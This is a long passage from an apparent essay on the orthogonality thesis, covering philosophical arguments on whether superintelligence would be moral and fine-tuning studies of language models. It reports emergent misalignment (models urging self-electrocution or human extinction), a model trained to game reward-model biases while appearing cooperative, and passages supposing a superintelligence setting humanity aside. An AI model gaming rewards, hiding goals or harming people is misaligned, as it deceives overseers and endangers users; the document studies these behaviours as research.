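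### Whether a superintelligence would find moral truths

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discusses the Kantian alternative to Hume's view in *The Singularity*, his study of the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Kantians hold that morality binds every rational being, so a machine that became more rational might be expected to become morally better as well.

People who expect a highly capable machine to reason its way to moral truths often compare those truths with mathematical ones. A machine able to overpower humanity would know a great deal of mathematics, which it could not have learned by observation alone. If its general ability to reason gave it calculus, the same ability ought to work on moral questions. Being able to imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips is not much evidence that one could exist. We can also easily imagine a machine that reasons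 superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, yet nobody expects to meet one.

The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 = 54 can discover the mistake by counting, because the belief conflicts with others they hold. But an evil goal need not conflict with anything else a person believes or wants. The philosopher Allan Gibbard illustrated this with a completely consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Reasoning that only removes contradictions would not change this Caligula's goal. A moral rationalist therefore needs reason to show that some goals are wrong even though they are consistent.

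Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is meant to show that reason can judge ends. The man makes no factual mistake, yet most people find his preference irrational. This is some evidence that people can recognise a bad end directly. But everyone who reacts this way also cares about their own pain on every day of the week, so the reaction may come from that shared concern. A mind without it might not find his preference irrational.

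### Petersen's argument from vague goals

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks there is a route to moral machines that avoids most of this dispute. His paper *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) starts from premises he takes Bostrom to accept, one of which is that nearly any interesting goal is vague. A machine told to maximise paperclips has to know whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine will have to learn the rest of its goal.

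Learning an instrumental goal is straightforward, because the machine can check whether pursuing it helps achieve its final goal. Learning a final goal raises a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that was its final one all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

Petersen proposes coherence reasoning, which means adjusting beliefs and goals together until they fit, with all of them open to revision. A goal that both requires and rules out very short paperclips has to change, and so does a goal of making them from a material that doesn't exist. Petersen says coherence can guide these changes but is too formal to count as a goal itself. He also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between choosing a final goal and working out what a vague one means. When Dickens's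 Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, one could say that he has changed his final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and has learned what it consists of.

Coherence also applies over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, a woman with the Tuesday preference. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day, so she has to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen says Hortense is in effect changing her goals twice a week. By Bostrom's own argument for goal-content integrity, she is therefore reasoning badly about means as well as having an odd end.

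Petersen argues that a coherent agent has to plan as though its future selves will cooperate with it. Software can copy and rewrite itself, and he thinks there will often be no fact about whether a later program is the same agent or a descendant. The goal that one program passes to the next connects them. He then argues that a machine that treats its successors' goals as continuous with its own should treat its predecessors' goals the same way, and its predecessors include the engineers who built it. The engineers got their goals partly from other people. As the machine traces these connections it finds no clear place to stop, so it ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen says is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

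The backward step, from a machine checking its successors' goals to checking its own, is the hardest to accept. The machine checks its successors' goals because it wants more paperclips, and that gives it no reason to check its own goal against its engineers' wider wishes. A woman may understand perfectly why her parents raised her to run the family firm and still become a dentist. The engineers' intentions matter for working out what a vague goal means, but the machine could consult them to decide whether staples count as paperclips without caring what happens to the engineers.

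Petersen gives his conclusion about a 30% chance of being true, because it depends on several plausible claims all being true. He also admits an exception in which engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and such a simple goal might be enough for a superintelligence. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and people would be in serious trouble.

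A paperclip can be defined by listing alloys and tolerances, but an owner's wishes cannot, so an obedient machine would have to learn its goal. If Petersen is right, a machine that started out serving one owner would come to weigh that owner's wishes against everyone else's. His argument might not apply to a paperclip maker whose goal can be fully specified in advance, so it counts more heavily against the hope for an obedient machine than against the fear of a paperclip maker.

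### Moral truth that doesn't favour people

*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) reaches the same imbalance by a different argument. A short-sighted machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being rational in the sense that matters to Kantians, and moral truths might never influence it. A reliably friendly machine would have to understand first-hand what it is to fail at a goal or have a painful experience. It would have to be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents.

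Those values might not favour humans. The essay suggests that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which people are irrelevant. A machine designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set people aside, and they could end up worse off than if nobody had tried to make it friendly.

Someone who doubts that there is a cosmic purpose can still accept the logical point. For example, if morality requires as much happiness as possible, and machines could hold far more happiness than human bodies, a moral superintelligence might want to replace us. Dung remarks that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That reply is consistent, but it would hardly reassure someone who wanted AI only to help with their own goals.

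### Knowing what is wrong without caring

Dung's main target is a version of the Tall Order that Häggström set out in 2018. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that people and machines can know them (the denial of moral scepticism), and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

The premises have considerable support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% towards internalism. These figures don't show how many held both views. The share would be about 27% if the views were unrelated, and it could be as low as 7%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would put the share below 27%. Many internalists also claim only that a moral judgement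 motivates someone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override this motivation. A superintelligence might not meet such conditions.

Dung grants the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument and says that it still doesn't rule out a dangerous superintelligence. His example is the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well and gives excellent ethical advice but has no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist but say that they aren't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, because a judgement without motivation doesn't count as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it wasn't sincere.

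Dung's reply seems right for anyone who treats internalism as a claim about what to call a moral judgement. Moral judgements then motivate by definition, but we can no longer assume that a superintelligence would find the moral truths, because a machine might never make a moral judgement in that sense, however intelligent it is. The reply is less effective against someone who thinks that understanding suffering actually causes concern in any mind capable of understanding it. But that is a psychological claim and needs its own evidence.

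His reply also means that an obedient machine is still possible. Even if strong internalism is true, a superintelligent servant could describe an order as monstrous, explain why with great insight, and carry it out. An owner who wanted unconditional obedience could still hope for it, and everyone else would still have reason to fear that owner.

### Whether Bostrom's fallbacks work for a servant

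Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could hold even if beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent could have a desire strong enough to override the motivation from its beliefs, it could lack the relevant moral beliefs, or its mind could contain nothing like beliefs or desires. Each has a counterpart for a machine whose final goal is to obey, but the counterparts work less well.

In principle, a strong enough desire to obey can override a machine's belief that an order is wrong. If that belief gives it an inclination of strength 3 to refuse, and its desire to obey has strength 10, it will obey. The orthogonality thesis requires only that such a machine be possible, but an owner needs the actual machine to keep this balance for years, as it learns more and receives orders nobody has thought of. If the inclination to refuse grows with understanding and reaches 11, the machine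 will stop obeying, perhaps in the middle of something important.

A machine might instead never form moral beliefs of its own and know only what people consider wrong. This is easy to imagine for a paperclip maker, which only needs to predict people. A servant has to interpret requests such as "treat the staff fairly" in cases its owner never considered. Predicting what the owner would call fair might be enough. But a machine that has to work out what is fair in hard cases every day seems more likely to form its own view of fairness than one that makes paperclips.

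The remaining possibility is an alien mind in which nothing corresponds to a belief or a desire. Such a mind could perhaps pursue paperclips, at least in the sense that it would keep filling the world with them. But an obedient machine has to take in orders and respond when they change, and it is doubtful that anything could do that without states that work like beliefs about what its owner wants. Bostrom's fallbacks therefore support the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence more than the hope that an obedient one would be reliable.

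### Korsgaard on the duty to take the means

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard criticizes instrumentalism by asking why anyone is required to take the means to their ends. Instrumentalists usually treat this requirement as obvious.

Suppose the factory owner says he wants to make pumps, knows he must order steel by noon, and goes to lunch instead. Instrumentalists want to call this irrational. But if his end is whatever he desires most at the time, then at noon his end was lunch, and he took effective means to it. On that account nobody could fail to take the means to their ends, so a rule telling people to take them wouldn't require anything. For the owner to have failed, his plan to make pumps must still have given him a reason to order steel when he wanted lunch more, and he must have regarded pumps as something he had reason to make. If so, requiring people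 to take the means to their ends presupposes some standard for the ends.

Rationalists, as critics of the Humean view are often called, argue that the requirement to take the means to one's ends holds whatever a person desires. Anyone who accepts it therefore accepts a demand of reason that doesn't come from desire, and can't reject the demands of morality just because they don't come from desire. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts that there is any such requirement. He argues that it would have to be one that we can reasonably expect people to meet and that they could violate, and that no interpretation, including Korsgaard's, passes both tests.

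Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument does not seem to affect separability, because it concerns what binds an agent, not how a system works. The planner that counts paperclips may be under no requirement to run the paperclip line, because it never judged paperclips worth making, but it will run the line anyway. Similarly, a route planner finds the shortest road to a destination it never judged worth visiting.

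Korsgaard has also defended the more ambitious Kantian claim that simply being an agent with a consistent policy for acting commits one to morality. Petersen points out that this would guarantee moral superintelligences if intelligence required that kind of agency. Gibbard meant his consistent Caligula as a counterexample to this claim. One could answer that Caligula isn't fully an agent, but then a superintelligence could also fall short of full agency and still be dangerous.

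Her argument affects what people should want from an AI that only supplies means. If the requirement to take the means to an end depends on judging that end, someone has to judge it. If an owner types in the first goal that occurs to him and the machine accepts it without question, they may produce a faultless plan that neither has any reason to carry out.

### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

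One especially simple version of the claim that moral beliefs would move a superintelligence is that wanting something just is believing it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute this mathematically in *Desire as belief* (1988). He answers an opponent who imagines a university department choosing between two candidates. A member votes for the one he would much rather not work with, because he believes that appointing that candidate would be good. The opponent says that belief has moved the member without desire.

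Lewis translates this idea into decision theory. Let V(A) be the degree to which a rational agent wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C(A is good) be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that A would be good. The thesis he calls Desire as Belief is

V(A) = C(A is good)

The equation has to hold for every A, whatever evidence the agent receives. Lewis's other premise is that learning that A is true doesn't change how much one wants it. This follows from how decision theory calculates V(A), as an average of the values of the different ways A could come true, each weighted by its probability given A. Learning that A is true doesn't change those probabilities.

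Before the agent learns A, the premises imply that it wants A to the degree C(A is good), its credence that A is good. After learning A, it wants A to the degree C(A is good | A), its credence that A is good given that A is true. If learning A doesn't change how much the agent wants it, these credences must be equal. The premises together therefore have the strange consequence that A and the goodness of A must be statistically independent, and must remain so whatever else the agent could learn.

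One ordinary piece of evidence can break the independence between whether something will happen and whether it would be good. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to four possibilities: the factory will or won't make pumps tomorrow, and in each case making them would or wouldn't be good. A foreman it trusts then says that the factory will either make pumps or miss doing something good. This rules out the possibility that the factory makes no pumps and making them would not have been good, so the agent spreads that quarter of its credence evenly over the other three.

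| Possibility | Before the foreman speaks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, and making them is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Pumps, and making them is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No pumps, though making them would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No pumps, and making them would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence that making pumps is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same credence, given that the factory makes them | 1/2 | 1/2 |

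After hearing the foreman, the agent should want pumps to degree 2/3. If it then learns that the factory is making them, it should want them only to degree 1/2, although learning this was not supposed to change how much it wanted them. Lewis concludes that a rational agent must give up either Desire as Belief or the standard rule for learning from evidence, and should keep the rule.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, agree that the premises conflict but would sometimes drop the premise about learning A. The foreman's remark links whether the factory will make pumps with whether it should, so they say it is no surprise that news about one changes the agent's view of the other. They compare someone who is better at the high jump than at sprinting and so prefers a decathlon scoring system that favours jumpers. If this person learned that they were going to run a very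 fast 100 metres, they might prefer a system that favours sprinters.

They also show that Desire as Belief is consistent if one keeps facts and values apart. In their model, the agent's beliefs about plain facts are independent of its beliefs about what would be good, and its evidence consists only of plain facts, so it never receives a mixed remark like the foreman's. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that knowledge will improve a machine, because such an agent could learn every physical fact about the universe without changing its mind about what is good. If it started out believing that only paperclips were good, it could improve only through moral reflection or some other evidence about values.

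Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, strengthened Lewis's result but thought his opponents could retreat to more plausible versions of their view. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, develop a version in which what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind. The content of "making pumps is good" can then change as the agent's credences change, and the proof no longer works because it holds that proposition fixed. Lewis had anticipated this move and called it too easy, since nothing would make the proposition about objective goodness. His complaint is serious here because, if goodness can vary with the agent, "good" for a paperclip maker could mean whatever produces paperclips, and the maker's beliefs about the good would not protect people.

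Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, thinks that the proof itself is faulty. The table assigns credence separately to two propositions, that the factory makes pumps and that its doing so is good. Campbell argues that Desire as Belief doesn't allow this. If the thesis is true, the credence that making pumps is good has to equal the credence that something good happens, given that the factory makes pumps. That figure is already conditional on the factory making pumps, so learning that it does can't change it. He admits that Lewis could fall back on his own earlier argument that no proposition can always match a conditional credence in this way, but points out that this result is also controversial.

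Moral rationalists about superintelligence have less need of these repairs, because Lewis did not try to refute a version of his opponent's view that suits them better. In this version V(A) = C(G | A), where G says that something objectively good happens. The foreman's remark poses no problem for it, because with G in place of "making pumps is good" in the table, the agent wants pumps to degree 1/2 before the remark, after it, and after learning that the factory is making them. Campbell reports that Lewis found this version comparatively unproblematic. It implies that all rational agents share one ultimate aim, which is the premise needed to argue that the paperclip maker would reform.

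Broome (1991) likewise argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that people on both sides should accept that a rational person desires things according to their expected goodness, and that this fits decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that the thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) show in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that every version with only two levels of goodness fails, and their proof doesn't use Lewis's premise about learning. They find that versions with many levels are consistent if the content of propositions about value isn't fixed.

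A consistency proof would still not show that a superintelligence must desire the good. The formula V(A) = C(G | A) is expected utility with U set to 1 if something good happens and 0 otherwise. Setting U to the number of paperclips is just as consistent. Engineers who knew how could perhaps build a machine that wanted whatever was good and was uncertain what that was, but its goal would come from their choice rather than from its intelligence.

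### If reason excludes only some ends

Reason might judge ends without picking out one correct set of them. Russell already allowed that an impossible aim is irrational, and Petersen's standard of coherence also excludes self-contradictory aims. Neither restriction reduces the danger much, since making paperclips is a possible and consistent goal.

If reason also excluded cruelty for its own sake, no superintelligence could be like Caligula, but the fear and the hope would be almost unchanged. A paperclip maker would still be possible, because it kills people for their atoms and doesn't care whether they suffer. An obedient servant would still be possible too, and it could even carry out a human Caligula's orders, since it would be cruel only as a means of serving him.

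To change how either machine behaves, reason would have to restrict means as well. Perhaps any superintelligence would see that it must not kill people for a trivial benefit, and would be motivated by this, while reason left open what else to pursue. It could still devote itself to paperclips, but only with steel that people could spare. A servant could make pumps, bicycles or paperclips as its owner preferred, and would refuse only the worst orders. This would be a version of what Armstrong calls incompleteness. It is the most favourable combination for people, because it removes the worst of what they fear from such machines and keeps most of what they hope for. But it is a demanding requirement, since reason would have to supply a rule that happens to protect human beings and make it outweigh all the machine's other goals.

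Another weaker claim is that intelligence usually comes with moral abilities, even if it may not have to. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to morally relevant facts and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, a superintelligence without moral abilities might be possible but would be hard to build, because removing those abilities would damage its other skills. A company that wanted an obedient AI with no scruples would have to accept a less capable one, and so would someone who wanted a machine to make paperclips at any cost.

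Dung answers Railton that a machine could have the abilities and lack the motive to use them, just as a con artist may be unusually sensitive to other people's feelings without caring about them. He thinks undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn particular skills. Railton's evidence comes from human beings, whose feelings and reasoning develop together from infancy, but engineers don't have to train machines that way.

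## Whether goals and abilities separate in trained models

Language models offer a partial test of whether goals and abilities separate, because developers build their abilities and shape their conduct in largely separate stages. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. They then fine-tune it, training it a little further on examples chosen to shape how it behaves. If goals and abilities separate, developers should be able to fine-tune copies of one network to behave very differently while leaving their abilities roughly unchanged.

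The test is only partial because nobody knows whether a language model has final goals. Researchers can measure a model's conduct, such as how often it deceives people or encourages violence, but this is indirect evidence of any goals it may have.

### One model trained towards different conduct

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models separately on each of thirteen datasets, producing 104 versions. Each dataset taught a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong financial advice. Twelve of the datasets had a matching control set with the same questions and good answers, so the researchers could compare two versions of one model that differed only in the answers they had learned to give.

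They tested every version on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the subject of the training, so a model trained on insecure code could not score badly just by writing more of it. Two language models from different developers graded the answers. If a kind of bad conduct appeared in a fraction *r* of a model's answers before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its shift was

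(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 20% of answers to 44% gives a shift of 0.3, because the rate rose by 24 of a possible 80 points. To see what happened to the models' abilities, the researchers gave them tests of knowledge, numerical reasoning and following instructions that a computer can mark. The table gives each model's averages over the thirteen sets. The last number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

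| Model | Shift towards bad conduct | Change in ability score (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
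| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ability scores changed by at most 1.7 points in six of the eight models. Llama's conduct became much worse while its abilities hardly changed. The two Gemma-3 models shifted towards bad conduct by almost the same amount, but one lost nearly six points of ability and the other gained a little. The control versions showed almost no shift, so the change came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

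The last column shows that answers to open questions often became confused, even in models whose ability scores held up, so the short tests with definite answers probably missed some loss of skill. Domingues and colleagues treat the confusion as a side effect of fine-tuning, because it doesn't closely match the shift in conduct. They also warn that part of Ministral's shift may come from lost ability. They trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between training runs. The last model barely changed, which they suggest may be because their fine-tuning method could adjust only some parts of its unusual architecture.

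These results support the orthogonality thesis over a small range of conduct, since one network can behave decently or badly with about the same measured skill. They support the hope for an AI that only supplies means less directly, because developers who want an obedient machine need more than the ability to change its conduct without ruining its skills. They apparently have that ability, but they must also get the change they intended.

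In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a stranger aim. They taught it about supposed biases in the programs that developers use to score a model's answers, and rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It then exploited others without having been rewarded for doing so, as though it had acquired the general aim of doing whatever the programs would score highly. Four teams of investigators tried to discover the aim without being told what it was, and three succeeded. The experiment is some evidence that an able model can have a peculiar aim. It also shows that a model can seem cooperative while it serves something other than its users.

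Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which carry out requests that the public versions refuse, and use them to measure which dangerous tasks the models could do. This makes sense only if a model's willingness to do a task is largely separate from its ability to do it. These versions are the closest existing thing to Simon's gun for hire, and they suggest that an AI can be very willing to serve without being less capable.

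### When a narrow lesson spreads

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to Domingues and colleagues, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who needed money quickly, and argued for getting rid of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it by training models on bad advice, on cheating at harmless tasks, and even on examples that look innocent individually.

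Emergent misalignment is better evidence that a model's aims are tied to one another than that they are tied to its abilities. Teaching a model a narrow skill changed what it seemed to be aiming at, but most of the models in the table, which come from the same kind of experiment, kept their abilities. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis allows for ties between goals, since he never claimed that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

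One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many sorts of people from the text it reads, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a villainous character it could already imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by identifying a small set of directions in a model's internal activity and blocking activity along them throughout fine-tuning. With this block, none of the graded answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without it and 27.5% when the researchers blocked an equally large set of random directions. When they added activity along the original directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned, it also became misaligned, and more so as they added more.

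The blocked model's coherence score also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so it didn't need these directions to answer sensibly. This supports the view that conduct can be separated from ability. But the same directions affected conduct on many subjects at once, so developers who try to change one habit may change others too.

Other studies suggest that the spreading depends on structure that existed before fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares separately fine-tuned models and finds that three of the five most important attention heads (small components that move information between words) are in the same places in all of them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, show that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer afterwards. They also tried different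 training schedules, but found no convincing version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover almost at once after training on a few good examples, but that this recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models into and out of misalignment repeatedly. The paper suggests that the effect may partly reflect such surface features and the way people test for it. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, training on insecure code produced, on average, no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley's team had used, though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger test.

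If the effect is real, it only modestly supports the possibility of arbitrary goals. The misaligned models took on a type of character familiar from fiction and the worst parts of the internet, as one would expect of systems that learned from human writing. They didn't adopt a goal like counting grains of sand. They do show that a capable model will not necessarily treat people well.

Emergent misalignment is a more serious problem for obedience, because designers have to give a model one particular goal and no competing ones. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could be misaligned in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of versions with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad conduct. A developer who relied on a single score could therefore remove one fault and not notice that another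 had grown. They also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that after some remedies a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when something in the context triggers it.

LeCun replied to Russell that designers can correct a machine's objective whenever bad behaviour appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, more training repeatedly restored good behaviour, which partly supports him. But if the training only hides a fault, people are less likely to notice it in time.

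### Preferences that nobody specified

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers choose the behavior they teach. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked whether models acquire values nobody meant to give them. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes across many scenarios and checked whether the answers fitted a utility function, like the U that scores pumps or paperclips.

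If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C, or no set of scores will match its choices. A model that chose by tossing a coin would prefer three outcomes in a circle (A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse) one time in four, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Ten outcomes contain 120 groups of three, so it would produce about 30 circles. Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models had increasingly coherent preferences, and conclude that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

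The finding bears on both conclusions. If a model can develop values that nobody chose, a superintelligence might have goals its makers never considered, as people who fear the paperclip maker expect. An AI that only supplies means isn't supposed to have settled preferences of its own, and it would serve less reliably if those preferences grew firmer as it became more capable.

However, a forced choice only shows which option a model names, and a model might name an option consistently without doing anything to bring it about. People's preferences overlap a great deal, so a model that became better at predicting what people write would probably also give more consistent answers about what is preferable. The experiment would be more convincing if the same preferences appeared under many wordings and guided what the model did in long tasks.

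Even on the most sceptical reading, ability and preference did not vary independently in these models, because the more capable ones had more orderly preferences. Someone could accept this and still hold that orderly preferences can have almost any content.

### Goals at an oblique angle

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that some connection of this sort should hold for any mind. She rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality, which says that wanting something adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. She also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree, and that minds don't divide neatly into a part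 that learns and a part that wants.

One of Taylor's arguments is that no limited agent can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world, so a less intelligent agent's preferences will often be inconsistent. Suppose an agent prefers pumps to bicycles, bicycles to paperclips and paperclips to pumps, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. It can pay three pence and end up with what it started with. A more intelligent agent would tend to lose such preferences, so not every combination of preferences and intelligence is equally natural. The pattern that Mazeika and colleagues report is what one would expect from this argument. But the argument concerns how consistent an agent's preferences are, and an agent that wants only paperclips has very consistent preferences. Taylor herself says that entities like the paperclip maker seem possible.

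Another argument is that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. It rests on a proof that an agent's choices all stay the same if it considers certain situations more probable and values outcomes in those situations less by the same factor. Suppose line 1 makes 100 pumps on a dry day and 40 on a wet one, while line 2 makes 60 on a dry day and 70 on a wet one. Two planners who disagree about the chance of a dry day and about how much a pump is worth on one will still choose the same line if those differences cancel out.

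| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dry day | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of a pump made on a dry day | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value of a pump made on a wet day | 1 | 1 |
| Score for line 1 | 70 | 46.7 |
| Score for line 2 | 65 | 43.3 |

Planner B's scores are always two-thirds of planner A's, so both planners run line 1, and they would make the same choice whatever lines the factory had. Since intelligence obviously affects beliefs, Taylor thinks it is unlikely to leave values unchanged when beliefs and values are so hard to tell apart. She considers this argument weaker than the one about limited minds, and she is right, because someone could test the planners' beliefs separately by asking both for a weather forecast and checking it against the weather.

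With language models, however, the ambiguity is a practical problem. Domingues and colleagues point out that when a fine-tuned model gives a false answer, it may have lost knowledge or its disposition may have changed, and that their ability tests don't fully settle which. They can ask the model other questions, but it may not answer those honestly either.

Taylor's most distinctive evidence is an algorithm called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It simulates a market in which more and more programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, as a final goal can under the orthogonality thesis. Yet even these probabilities keep shifting towards consistency with the algorithm's other probabilities, and nobody can tell in advance which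 statements are undecidable. She infers that the best available model of a limited reasoner has no part that resembles a fixed goal. This is suggestive, but the algorithm assigns probabilities and doesn't act, so it is evidence about goals only if one already accepts that beliefs and values are hard to separate.

She also argues, much as Totschnig does, that a goal based on one picture of the world has to change when that picture changes. Making paperclips seems to her like a goal for a mind of roughly human intelligence, because a much more intelligent mind might describe the world in terms that make paperclips an awkward category.

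Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only three degrees, though she says it is unclear what the number measures. One commenter suggested 60 degrees. Very intelligent machines could differ a good deal in their goals if the angle were 60 degrees, but hardly at all if it were three.

Taylor's view counts more against the hope for an AI that perfectly serves human goals than against the fear of an AI with strange ones. She thinks superintelligences wouldn't all converge on the same values, so they could still have values that people would find alien. She also thinks a superintelligence can't be aligned with people's existing values, because those values would have to be translated into its picture of the world and would change in the process. A commenter replied that alignment remains as important as ever if different machines can end up with different values and only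 some of those are good for us. Taylor answered that people would have less influence over the result than they hope, and that working with existing tendencies is more realistic than ignoring them.

### Models that pick up values with their knowledge

Francis Heylighen, whose *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls paperclip scenarios unrealistic, also denies that goals and abilities separate, but his conclusion about language models is much more optimistic. He starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of determining which facts and possibilities matter. With about 30 legal moves at each of 60 turns, a chess program would have to examine about 4 × 10^88 sequences to be sure of finding the best one, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The problem is even harder in everyday life, where there is no fixed list of moves. A mind that judged every possible plan by its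 effect on one goal would never finish, so Heylighen concludes that any intelligent mind needs values to determine what it should ignore.

Organisms got such values from evolution. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Language models, he argues, got theirs from human writing. A model continues a text with words that are plausible in the context, and what people find plausible depends on what they think is true and what they think is acceptable. A model given the opening "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with "wrong" or something similar. Asked to design a factory that maximises paperclips, it will not propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

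This explains well why present models seldom behave like the paperclip maker, but it is a weaker argument that nothing intelligent could. Programs that play Go superbly don't examine every sequence of moves either. They learn which moves are likely to win. The values that solve the frame problem need only suit the machine's goal, so a paperclip maker could judge well what matters for making paperclips without any sense of what matters to people. Heylighen could reply that Go has fixed rules and the world doesn't, and that a machine that pursued only one measure would be too rigid to cope with surprises. That is a reasonable doubt about whether such a machine could learn enough, but it doesn't show that human values are the only ones it could use.

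The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that the values a model absorbs are less secure than his examples imply. Human writing includes plenty of murderous prose, and brief fine-tuning was enough to bring out conduct that he considers practically impossible for an ordinary model. He does call the values of present systems "acquired preferences", and admits that people can get round the safeguards developers add. His account therefore explains how a model behaves by default better than how it could be made to behave.

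On obedience, Heylighen largely agrees with Drexler that language models take their goals from their users, because people select these systems for being useful and not for surviving. He too worries more about models that are too eager to please, and says they have contributed to psychosis and suicide by confirming unhealthy beliefs. But if knowledge and values can't be separated, a language model can't be an instrument that serves any end whatever. Heylighen accepts this, and thinks the real task is to ensure that models apply the ethical values they have learned when users ask for something harmful.

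Heylighen warns about a different kind of AI, agents that people let copy themselves with variations. The agents that spread best would become more common, whether or not they were useful, and might come to compete with people for resources such as electricity. His position therefore depends on how developers select their systems, and he gives no assurance about systems selected in another way.

### What developers allow a model to want

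Companies that make language models have to decide how far a model should simply do what it is asked. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents in which they give different answers.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's document, the model should follow a chain of command that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of developers who build products with the model, then those of users. A few hard rules, mainly against contributing to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking, override everything else. Most other rules are defaults that people can change. If somebody asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

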